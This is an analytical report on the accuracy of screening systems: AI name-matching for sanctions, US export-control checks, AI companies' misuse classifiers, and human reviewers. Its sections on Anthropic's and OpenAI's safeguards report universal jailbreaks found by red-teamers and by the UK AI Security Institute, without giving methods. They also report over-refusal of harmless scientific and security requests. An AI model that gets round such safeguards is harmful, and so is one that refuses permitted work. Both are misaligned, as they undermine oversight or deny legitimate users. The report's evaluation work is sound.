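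The models' improvement in detection depended on which software they were compared with. The larger models found 40% more true matches than the average of four basic fuzzy methods, but the gain fell to about 17% when the researchers first cleaned up the text and wrote out common abbreviations. Against the weighted ratio, the strongest conventional method, the gain was 11%. A software company could therefore truthfully advertise a gain of 40% or 11% for the same product. The reduction in false alarms was nearly the same in both comparisons, at 91% against the basic methods and 92% against the weighted ratio. The smaller models also found 11% more matches than the weighted ratio and cut false alarms by 80%.

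These changes are relative, so an 11% gain doesn't mean that recall rose by 11 percentage points. Because recall can't exceed 100%, the weighted ratio must have found at most about 90% of the true matches. Half of all the true matches were identical copies, which it would always find, so it found at most about 80% of the names and addresses that GPT-4o had altered. A bank whose software already finds 95% of true matches could not gain 11%.

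The language models mostly gave scores near 0 or near 100, while the fuzzy methods often gave high scores to both kinds of close variant. Raising the threshold from 80 to 95 sharply reduced the fuzzy methods' recall but barely affected the models'. Allen and Hatfield conclude that a bank could probably set a very high threshold for a language model without losing many matches. But the bank probably couldn't recover many of the model's misses by lowering the threshold a little, because a missed match may score close to zero.

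### Speed and the cascade

The larger models took an average of 179.8 seconds to make 400 comparisons, or about 0.45 seconds each. The fuzzy methods took 0.007 seconds for all 400. At their speed, the larger models would take 75 minutes to compare one payee with 10,000 names, one after another.

Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade that accepts identical pairs as matches at once and calculates the weighted ratio for the rest. Pairs that score below 45 pass, pairs that score above 98 count as matches, and only those in between go to a language model. This cut the average time for the larger models by 45%, to 99.3 seconds, and the version with the fastest large model took 49.4 seconds. The area under the precision-recall curve stayed at about 99%.

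The 45% also depends on the mix of cases. Half the pairs in the main test were identical or obviously different, and the cascade can settle most of those without a language model. If the 400 pairs had the same mix, the saving should be about half. A bank compares each payee mainly with names that are nothing like it, so it could save much more. It is less certain that the bank would get the same accuracy, because the researchers chose the two limits by looking at errors in their own data. A bank would need to test those limits on new cases.

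### What the test left out

Allen and Hatfield acknowledge that they tested organisations but not individuals, because the lists contain many phonetic spellings of people's names, which they did not set out to study. They used entries from ten countries, including France, Canada and Australia, whose languages they felt able to check. Those countries' main languages all use the Roman alphabet, whereas the most common original languages on OFAC's lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The study therefore provides little evidence about the names that are probably hardest to match.

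GPT-4o also generated the variations, so they may differ from the ones that occur in bank records. The researchers used a separate model to keep the test independent of the models being tested. But models from different families tend to make some of the same mistakes, and a variation that one model generates may be easy for another to recognise. None of the variations came from people trying to get past a bank's screen. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

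### What changes when matches are rare

Only half of the 2,756 comparisons were difficult, so a tool that judged the identical and obviously different pairs correctly and guessed at random on the rest would be 75% accurate. The share of true matches affects precision even more. A hypothetical tool with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have 99% precision on the test's even mix of matches and non-matches, but only 0.1% on a million payments with ten true matches. A bank therefore can't expect the same precision on its own payments as in such a test.

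The relative improvement is more useful, if it carries over. Suppose one in 1,000 of a bank's alarms is real before it adopts a language model. With 92% fewer false alarms and 11% more detections, every 1,000 alarms would become about 80 false ones and 1.11 true ones, so one in 73 would be real. Reviewers would have 81 alarms to check instead of 1,000, but nearly 99% of them would still be false.

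The improvement may not carry over fully to a real bank, because in the test an identical name was always a true match. A bank's customer may share a name with someone on the list but be a different person, and comparing the two names cannot remove that false alarm. If namesakes caused 30% of the bank's false alarms and the language model removed 92% of the others, one alarm in about 320 would be real instead of one in 73. To do better, the bank would have to give the model other information, such as dates of birth.

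### What British regulators found

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tests financial firms' screening tools with its own data. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) reported that some tools were so sensitive that they overwhelmed staff with false alarms, while others missed sanctioned people when a name was changed even slightly. Some tools did not flag certain names on the official list, and the firms could not always justify the omission.

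The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) gives overall figures from later tests. When a name matched the list exactly, "90% of alerts raised during testing correctly identified the relevant sanctioned party", compared with 75% for slightly different spellings. A share of alerts would normally be precision, but the FCA presents these figures as evidence of how well firms identify sanctioned people, which is closer to recall. If they are recall, the tools missed a tenth of the exact names and a quarter of the variants. Precision would not show how many names the tools missed. The FCA says results improved during the testing but doesn't give a false positive rate.

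A tool can miss an exact name if the name isn't in the list it uses. The FCA found errors and omissions in lists from outside suppliers, as well as late updates. At one wholesale bank, a fault between two internal systems meant that the bank did not screen a set of transactions for an extended period, and it discovered this only in a later review. Allen and Hatfield's test could not have revealed such failures, because it gave the software both names. The recall that matters to a bank is roughly

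share of payments screened × share of listed names loaded × recall of the name matching

If those shares were 98%, 97% and 95%, the bank would catch only about 90% of payments to listed people, even though its matching software had 95% recall.

People in the industry often say that 90% to 95% of sanctions alarms are false. That figure doesn't appear in the FCA's reviews or in Allen and Hatfield, so it is hard to know what it measures. The FCA's figures suggest that the true share may be higher for most firms, because a firm that judges its alarms correctly and finds no true match has had only false alarms. Among firms that reported using automated or repeated screening in 2024–25, 95% had found no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had found none among the payments they screened.

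Such a firm's records would look the same whether it had no sanctioned customers or had missed them all. True matches do exist in Britain, where firms and others reported frozen assets worth a total of £37 billion in 2024–25, but they seem to be concentrated in a small number of firms. A small payment company could therefore learn very little about its own alarms from an industry-wide figure.

### Two missed names

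Enforcement notices show in more detail how a listed name can get through screening. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019) describes a case involving Apple. In February 2015, OFAC listed SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company whose apps Apple sold, as a narcotics trafficker. Apple screened its developers against the new entries the same day, but its tool failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list, even though "d.o.o." is the Slovenian abbreviation for a limited company.

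Apple also had the company's correct address and the full name of its owner, whom OFAC had listed too. But Apple had recorded the owner as an account administrator and screened only developers. It identified the company in February 2017, after improving its tool, but continued to make some payments for the apps for several more months. Apple made 47 payments in all and agreed to pay $466,912 to settle the case.

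In February 2023, a person under British sanctions opened an account at Bank of Scotland with a British passport that spelled their Russian name differently from the official list. The bank's sanctions screening software did not flag the different spelling, and the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383 before it restricted the account. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), which enforces Britain's financial sanctions, reported the case in *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026).

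A second screen, for politicians and other prominent people, used a commercial list that included the other spelling, and it did raise an alarm the day after the account opened. A reviewer began to look into the alarm 13 days later and found that the customer had been under sanctions, but wrongly concluded that both Britain and the EU had lifted them, when only the EU had. Another £75,000 reached the account over the next four days. The bank found the mistake while investigating a related account and reported it to OFSI, which set a penalty of £160,000 after a 50% discount for disclosure.

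OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) includes "Automation is not a safety net" among the lessons from the case. But the human mistake was more expensive, because nearly all the money arrived after software that screens for prominent people had flagged the customer and a reviewer had found the relevant facts.

In both cases, the company already held other information that could have revealed the match. A screen that also compared addresses might have caught SIS. Allen and Hatfield tested names and addresses separately, so their results don't show how much a bank would gain by combining them. Enforcement cases can't provide a miss rate either, because Apple and Bank of Scotland both reported themselves, and nobody knows how many similar misses other companies haven't discovered.

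### Why exports are harder to screen

A sanctions screen can often look for a name on a list, but an exporter also has to judge the goods, the end user and the end use. A thermal camera might be legal to sell to a factory but not to a foreign army, and the factory might pass it on. The buyer may also be a new trading company that is not on any list.

The software may also have to get several judgements right for the same shipment. Suppose an export is illegal because controlled goods are going to a military user. If the software correctly identifies such goods and such users each 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will identify both in only 81% of cases. The end use can be even harder to determine, because the exporter often relies on what the buyer says.

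In June 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, began adding some addresses without names to its Entity List of restricted parties. Software that compares only buyers' names cannot match these entries. According to the law firm Torres Trade Law, BIS alleged that an affiliate of Teledyne exported thermal cameras to one of these addresses eight times without a licence after it was listed.

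The FCA reports that firms' controls for trade sanctions are less developed than those for financial sanctions, and that firms often have only partial information about a transaction. Some firms with large trade finance businesses are exploring AI to find anomalies in shipping documents, but the FCA gives no test results.

### How BIS chooses what to check

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) suggests that BIS still relied heavily on manual searches. Its auditors examined checks on foreign buyers in 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia and Belarus. Specialists chose which shipments to check by searching millions of records by hand and tracking them in spreadsheets. One specialist searched the past 12 months of shipments, and another went back as far as five years. BIS had no software to list suspicious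 shipments automatically.

BIS told the auditors that it was already working on "advanced, automated analytical tools", though the work depended on funding. *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) calls BIS's core technology "antiquated" and asks about commercial software and data. BIS does not appear to have published recall, precision or a false positive rate for any AI tool, and private exporters and software companies don't seem to have published a comparable test.

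The audit does make it possible to estimate the precision of the specialists' choices. They selected 676 shipments or buyers for checks:

| Result | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable: buyer followed the rules | 544 | 80.5% |
| Unfavourable: signs of a violation | 38 | 5.6% |
| Unverified: inspector could not complete the check | 94 | 13.9% |

BIS argued that the checks were effective because almost 20% were "non-favorable". That figure combines unfavourable results with unverified ones, such as when an inspector could not find the buyer or get into a building. An unverified buyer may be a front company, but the inspector has not confirmed a violation. Precision was 5.6% if only the unfavourable results count as positives, and 19.5% if every unverified buyer was also breaking the rules. The auditors' summary of BIS's reply changed "non-favorable" to "unfavorable", which makes it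 sound as if inspectors found signs of violations more than three times as often as they did.

The share of unfavourable results rose from 1.1% in 2022 to 7.2% in 2023. BIS may have become better at choosing shipments, or smugglers may have become more active. Nobody can tell which from these figures, because the specialists did not choose shipments at random and the auditors found no records of how the shipments were chosen. For the same reason, the 38 unfavourable results can't be used to estimate how many violations BIS missed.

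### Checks that came late or never happened

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined exports to China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024. BIS selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports for a check after delivery, or roughly one in 14,600. In its reply to the earlier audit, BIS had fairly objected to such comparisons because most American exports fall outside its authority or pose little risk. But even among the exports BIS selected, the auditors found 99 checks still open. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year.

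These delays also affect later screening. BIS keeps a watch list of suspicious buyers and looks more closely at their licence applications. In 13 cases, staff had not added Chinese parties to the list after an unsatisfactory check. The earlier audit found that staff took nearly two years to add some buyers. Until they were added, even a perfect name-matching tool would not have flagged them.

Penalty totals do not show whether BIS is finding a larger share of illegal exports, because a few large cases can dominate them. Kessler (2026), the head of the agency, told Congress that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but one recent settlement, with the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, was for $252 million.

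### Smuggled chips

AI chip smuggling shows how late a positive case can come to light. US enforcement officials acknowledged at a congressional hearing in February 2026 that smugglers were sending advanced chips overseas, the Lokmat Times reported. In December 2025, prosecutors disrupted a network responsible for at least $160 million of AI chip exports to mainland China and Hong Kong, according to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026). A separate indictment in March 2026 alleged that three people had used a front company in Thailand to buy chips for China.

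An exporter that sold to such a company might have recorded an ordinary sale to Thailand. A test run on those records before the investigation would have counted the screen as correct when it cleared the kind of shipment it was meant to stop.

Sometimes the rule itself is in dispute. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that American companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese firms' subsidiaries outside China. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, argues that companies may have made such sales for more than a year. A screen that treated those sales as legal could have scored well on a test based on the same reading of the rules and badly on one written after the guidance.

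The Commerce Department's auditors say that a BIS case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close. If an exporter waits for investigators to establish which sales were illegal, a test set of shipments from 2026 might not have reliable labels until 2030 or later. By then, smugglers will probably be using different front companies to buy different chips.

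## What do AI companies' figures on misuse detection show?

An AI company can test a screen by writing dangerous requests itself and seeing which get through, rather than waiting years for investigators. Anthropic reports that its 2026 screen refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which is roughly how often it wrongly stops harmless requests. OpenAI reports that its monitor catches 94.8% of dangerous biology conversations in a deliberately hard test. Neither company gives both the false-alarm rate and the catch rate for its system, so nobody outside the companies can work out what share of refusals are right.

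### From a request to a ban

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, then add separate screens. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a cascade of checks for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. A fast classifier picks out conversations on these topics, and a second model blocks any answer it judges to be in a forbidden category. In two of the three GPT-5.6 models, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity looks suspicious, the answer pauses until a further check clears or stops it. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from these classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

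A series of requests can be suspicious even when each one looks harmless, so companies also review whole accounts. At OpenAI, an account that passes a set risk level may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The company can then watch the account more closely, restrict it, or ban it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the later GPT-6 Astra can also apply stricter refusal rules to users flagged as high risk. This makes sense because dangerous requests are probably more common among flagged users, so by Bayes' rule a stricter screen raises fewer false alarms for each true one than it would if applied to everyone.

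Anthropic has a team of investigators who look for malicious use of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company shares the team's findings with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

A false positive does more harm when it leads to a ban than to a refusal, and more still when it leads to a police report. A user whose harmless question is refused can rephrase it, but one who is wrongly banned loses access, and one who is wrongly reported may have to deal with the police. A false positive rate that is tolerable for refusals could therefore be far too high for bans.

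### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's best-known screens are its Constitutional Classifiers. Their "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. An AI model generates thousands of examples of both kinds, and the classifiers learn from them. In the first version, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it.

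Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in a test of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded against Claude with the classifiers. Refusals of real users' conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not a statistically significant increase.

The 86% depends heavily on how the testers chose the prompts. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in the full paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, that they removed any prompt that failed against a model with no safety training. In a sample of prompts written by human red-teamers, only about 14% succeeded against Claude alone, and 0.5% succeeded against Claude with an early version of the classifiers. The synthetic prompts were also far from independent tests, since they all concerned the same ten questions about chemical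 weapons.

The paper's best-known results come from different versions of the system:

| Version | Refusals of real traffic | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | about 44% | over 3,000 hours of human red-teaming |
| Improved version with the same coverage | about 1.74% | a sample of the red-teamers' earlier prompts |
| Improved version covering chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without it | synthetic prompts |

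The red-teamers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. None of the 183 active participants found one, but the system they faced refused almost half of ordinary traffic. The "3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" and the "0.38%" come from different systems, and nobody had tested a single system in both ways.

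Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. If a person has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting all ten answers for a ten-step process is 0.6%. A single miss is therefore less damaging than in the DNA example, where one missed order may be enough. But the steps are no longer independent if the person has a universal jailbreak, which works on all of them.

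Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version that covered chemical weapons. It held for five days. By the end of the seventh, four participants had answers to all eight questions, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The success rate was 1.2% among the 339 participants Anthropic counts, who all got past at least one question, and 0.03% among all 13,960 people who tried the demo. The universal jailbreak matters more than either percentage, since anyone who learned the method could have used it.

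### Why the older system has two refusal rates

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger design that needs less computation. It judges each answer together with the request that prompted it. A probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, scores every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a larger classifier. The final score is the average of the two. The researchers found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than a second ordinary classifier's scores were. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, as one would expect from the formula for shared errors.

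The final system screened a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores requests without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a million exchanges would lead to about 55,000 second-stage checks and 500 refusals.

Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls this an 87% drop in refusals from the original system, based on comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design, and their version refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The drop from that rate is 32%.

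The researchers don't explain the gap between the 2025 and 2026 refusal rates, but several differences in set-up probably contributed. They set the rebuilt system's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, whereas the 2025 limits were looser. They measured the rebuilt system's refusals during its first week on real traffic, whereas the 2025 measurement used a sample of 5,000 conversations. The unit may also matter, because the 2026 rates are shares of queries. A conversation can contain many queries, so the same screen will usually interrupt a larger share of conversations than of queries.

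| System tested in 2026 | Refusals of real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Request and answer judged together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| The same, in two stages | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system, with the probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

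The final system therefore refuses more traffic than the two before it. Its main advantage over them is that it needs less computing power, about a fortieth of what the second system in the table needs.

### What 500 refusals in a million can show

The share of traffic that a screen refuses has two parts. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

refusal rate = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

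If dangerous exchanges are very rare, the first part is tiny and the refusal rate almost equals the false positive rate. Anthropic's summary uses this approximation when it describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, although Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals of all queries. The table shows how accurate the approximation is.

| Dangerous exchanges per million | Most that could be among the 500 refusals | Highest possible precision | False positive rate |
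|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.0499% to 0.05% |
| 10 | 10 | 2% | 0.049% to 0.05% |
| 100 | 100 | 20% | 0.04% to 0.05% |

In the first row, at most one refusal in 500 is correct. That error rate could still be acceptable for refusals, since the other 499 users can ask again and nobody has to pay a reviewer, but it would be far too high to justify banning all 500 people.

Recall could be anything from zero to 100% in all three rows. If one exchange in a million is dangerous, a screen that catches it and wrongly refuses 499 others has the same refusal rate as one that misses it and wrongly refuses 500. A company that halves its refusal rate may have built a better screen or just raised its threshold for refusing, and only a separate test on dangerous requests can distinguish the two.

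As with DNA orders, precision would be higher if positives included every request for forbidden technical detail, not only requests from people who intend harm.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

To look for misses, Cunningham and colleagues again paid red-teamers, who spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The researchers counted a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The red-teamers found one in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per 1,000.

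This is not a miss rate, so it doesn't show that the screen stopped 99.9995% of attempts. An attempt that got an answer to one question, or to five, didn't count as a high-risk vulnerability. The denominator also depends partly on the researchers' decision to count only attempts by users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, which they made to leave out people using the free access for something else.

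One discovery is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, which includes the rates of all three earlier systems. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the rebuilt older one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is likely but not certain. The four tests also were not identical, because the researchers changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between the second and third systems.

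Development time may be a better guide to the effort an attacker needs than the number of attempts. The one successful method took 30 hours to develop, though it did not work on all eight questions. The participants were also not the strongest possible attackers, since expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that lacked the probe. Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

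Weak points can also lie outside the classifier. In the 2025 test, one apparent universal jailbreak came from a fault in the software that connected the classifier to the model. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this fault, just as Allen and Hatfield's test of name matching would have missed a bank's failure to load the sanctions list.

### OpenAI's recall figures

OpenAI reports recall for the GPT-5.6 monitor directly. The test included borderline cases from real traffic, cases from the company's investigators and synthetic examples, and experts checked them.

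| What the monitor checked | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI doesn't report a false positive rate, precision or the number of test conversations with these figures. Without the number of conversations, nobody can calculate a confidence interval. The figures also can't be compared with the 98.7% for its 2025 monitor, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases for this test. The cases from investigators may make recall look better than it is, since somebody had already noticed them.

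The table allows a rough test of whether the two checks miss the same cases, assuming that "overall" means at least one of them flagged the conversation. In biology, the checks miss 12.3% and 10.3% of cases. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.3%, but they actually both miss 5.2%. In cybersecurity, independent checks would both miss about 5%, but the actual figure is 19.4%. Checking requests as well as answers raises recall in cybersecurity by less than one percentage point. The two checks apparently miss nearly the same cases there, so a third check of the same kind would probably add little.

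OpenAI also says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, block roughly ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those for earlier models. Better recall could explain the whole increase only if the earlier safeguards caught about a tenth or less of the same activity. Otherwise, either attacks became more common, or OpenAI now counts more activity as potentially harmful, or many of the extra blocks are false alarms. The company acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

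The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. It had access to the monitor's reasoning and live feedback, which real attackers don't have. OpenAI worked to fix the methods the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. With the best jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on. It solved none after OpenAI added more safeguards, but that result applies only to that one jailbreak.

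How well a model seems to resist misuse depends greatly on the test. These are four results for GPT-5.6 Sol or its monitor on dangerous biology requests:

| Test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mixture of synthetic, red-team and real prompts | Model alone gave a safe answer | 94.3% |
| Attacks designed to beat earlier models | Model alone refused | 10.3% |
| SecureBio's test | Model with safeguards refused | 66.2% |
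| OpenAI's difficult cases | Monitor raised an alarm | 94.8% |

The second test was bound to produce a low figure, because it used attacks selected because they worked on models like this one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of the same attacks. That is a large improvement, but people who want to misuse Astra will look for attacks that work on it.

### Who gets refused by mistake

SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, measured both kinds of error, which makes its test the most useful of the four.

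| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that should be refused: share refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests: share allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra misses half as many dangerous requests as Sol but refuses nearly five times as many harmless ones. If a company received a million biology requests like those in the test, 1,000 of them dangerous, Sol would refuse 662 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Astra would refuse 829 and about 47,000, or roughly 220 more harmless requests refused for each additional dangerous one. Ordinary biology questions are probably easier to recognise as harmless than the ones in the test, so the real number of harmless requests refused may be lower. The comparison also counts every dangerous request equally, although SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the answers a model gives can differ a good deal in risk.

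OpenAI's own tests of the models without the monitor also show an increase, but a smaller one. Refusals of harmless advanced biology requests fell from 30.4% for GPT-5.4 to 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose to 2.2% for Astra.

Refusals affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the ordinary classifiers did. Models also refused to help Acelas and colleagues with customer checks. If scientists sent 1% of all exchanges and received all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the screen refused 5% of their exchanges.

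The problem is harder in security work, because defenders often have to do what attackers do. OpenAI tested Astra on tasks that defenders need, including writing code to show that a software flaw is exploitable. Astra completed 2.4% of these exploit-writing tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted users. Refusing such a request is a false alarm if it came from a hospital's security team and a correct alarm if it came from a criminal, even though the text may be identical. Vetting provides evidence about the sender that even a better classifier couldn't get from the text, much as a DNA supplier's customer check provides evidence that the sequence doesn't contain. However, anyone who can steal or fake a trusted identity could get the same access.

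Anthropic decided in November 2026 to pause general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic could catch more dangerous requests just by lowering the filters' threshold, but that would also flag more legitimate requests. To show that the filters had improved, it would need to show fewer misses at the same false positive rate, or fewer false positives at the same recall.

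### Research that might have been legitimate

Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The 154-page report includes five cases of biological research, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In one, Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*).

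Anthropic could not determine whether the biological research was legitimate. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company erred on the side of caution because missing malicious work could have severe consequences. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

This applies the expected-cost rule without numbers, but the company has to apply the rule again at each further step. Anthropic also banned accounts. A ban harms an honest scientist much more than one refused request does, so it needs a higher probability of danger. A ban also needs to prevent something that the refusal alone would not, such as the same person trying again with different wording.

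The five cases don't give a precision figure, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many involved bad intentions, and Anthropic itself may never find out. Anywhere from none to all of the five alarms could have been right. The cases also don't show how common such requests are. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for the report and that they are not typical misuse. An increase in cases from one report to the next could mean more misuse, better detection or a different choice of examples.

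### An account that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI faced the opposite criticism after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over content about violence, and banned it. It considered telling the police but decided that the account did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone, which was its standard for a referral.

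In a test of recall, this account would count as a success, because the screen flagged it and the company acted. The ban stopped the person from using that account but did nothing about the danger they posed elsewhere. It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack, since the police would have needed grounds to act and the attack was still eight months away.

The decision looks different in hindsight because everyone now knows which flagged account mattered. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and one of the users will later attack somebody. Referring every account to the police would produce 9,999 false alarms, many of them about novelists, frightened teenagers or people in distress. Requiring evidence of an imminent plan might reduce the referrals to a few dozen, but it would miss an attacker who hadn't yet made a plan or didn't mention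 it to the chatbot.

A company could choose between these standards more sensibly if it knew how many referrals had led the police to a real threat, and how many later attackers had accounts that it flagged but didn't refer. It can learn the first number only if the police report back, and the second only after an attack, if investigators find the account.

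## Do people who check the alarms catch the machine's mistakes in experiments?

Companies often have a person make the final decision about a flagged account or order. This reviewer can clear false alarms but may also clear a true one. If an AI system recommends what to do about each alarm, the reviewer also has to notice when the recommendation is wrong.

Psychologists have found three effects that make people worse at this work. People miss more targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect) and as a long watch goes on (the vigilance decrement). They also tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong (automation bias). Each effect can lead a reviewer to clear a dangerous order, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not reduce another.

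### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search simulated baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

Experts show the same pattern. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 test mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case had been planted. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single study session.

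| | Ordinary work (about 1% with cancer) | Study session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy mammograms flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers during ordinary work. In the study session, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible to a reader who expected them. The two settings differed in the number of cancers, but one was also a clinic and the other a laboratory. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, because radiologists should try harder when they think the patients are real.

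Mitroff and Biggs used a phone game called Airport Scanner to study much rarer targets. Players searched X-ray images of luggage for 78 kinds of banned item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs's article, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, reports a logarithmic relationship between frequency and detection across millions of searches, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowers the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so low expectations may not explain the whole gap.

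In the game, players' success at spotting an item depended on how often that kind of item appeared, not just on how often a bag contained something banned. A reviewer at a DNA supplier might therefore notice a toxin that customers order every week but overlook one that nobody has ordered for years.

### Demanding more evidence and stopping sooner

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing a target. An observer may be unable to tell it from a harmless item, or may see something suspicious but want more evidence before saying "yes". In the standard model, every case gives the observer an amount of evidence, *x*. Harmless cases average zero and dangerous ones average *d*′, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The observer says "yes" when *x* is above a criterion, *k*. The distance between the two averages, *d*′, is called sensitivity,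 and it doesn't change when the observer demands more evidence by raising *k*.

The best criterion follows from Bayes' rule and the costs of the two errors. Evidence *x* multiplies the odds of danger by exp(*d*′*x* − *d*′²/2), and saying "yes" is worthwhile once the odds exceed *C*_false / *C*_miss. Solving for *x* gives

*k* = *d*′/2 + ln[ (1 − *b*)/*b* × *C*_false/*C*_miss ] / *d*′

Here *b* is the share of dangerous cases among those reaching the observer. For a reviewer, *b* is the screen's precision. When a smaller share of alarms is real, *k* rises, so the reviewer demands more evidence. The table shows what would happen to a reviewer with a sensitivity of 3 who treats both errors as equally bad.

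| Share of alarms that are real | Criterion | Real alarms confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.0 | 49% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.8 | 21% | 0.007% | 99.9% |

The last row matches the million-order example. In that example, the software flagged nearly all of the ten dangerous orders, but this reviewer would stop only about two of them. The reviewer is equally able to tell dangerous orders from safe ones in every row, yet has the highest accuracy in the row with the most misses.

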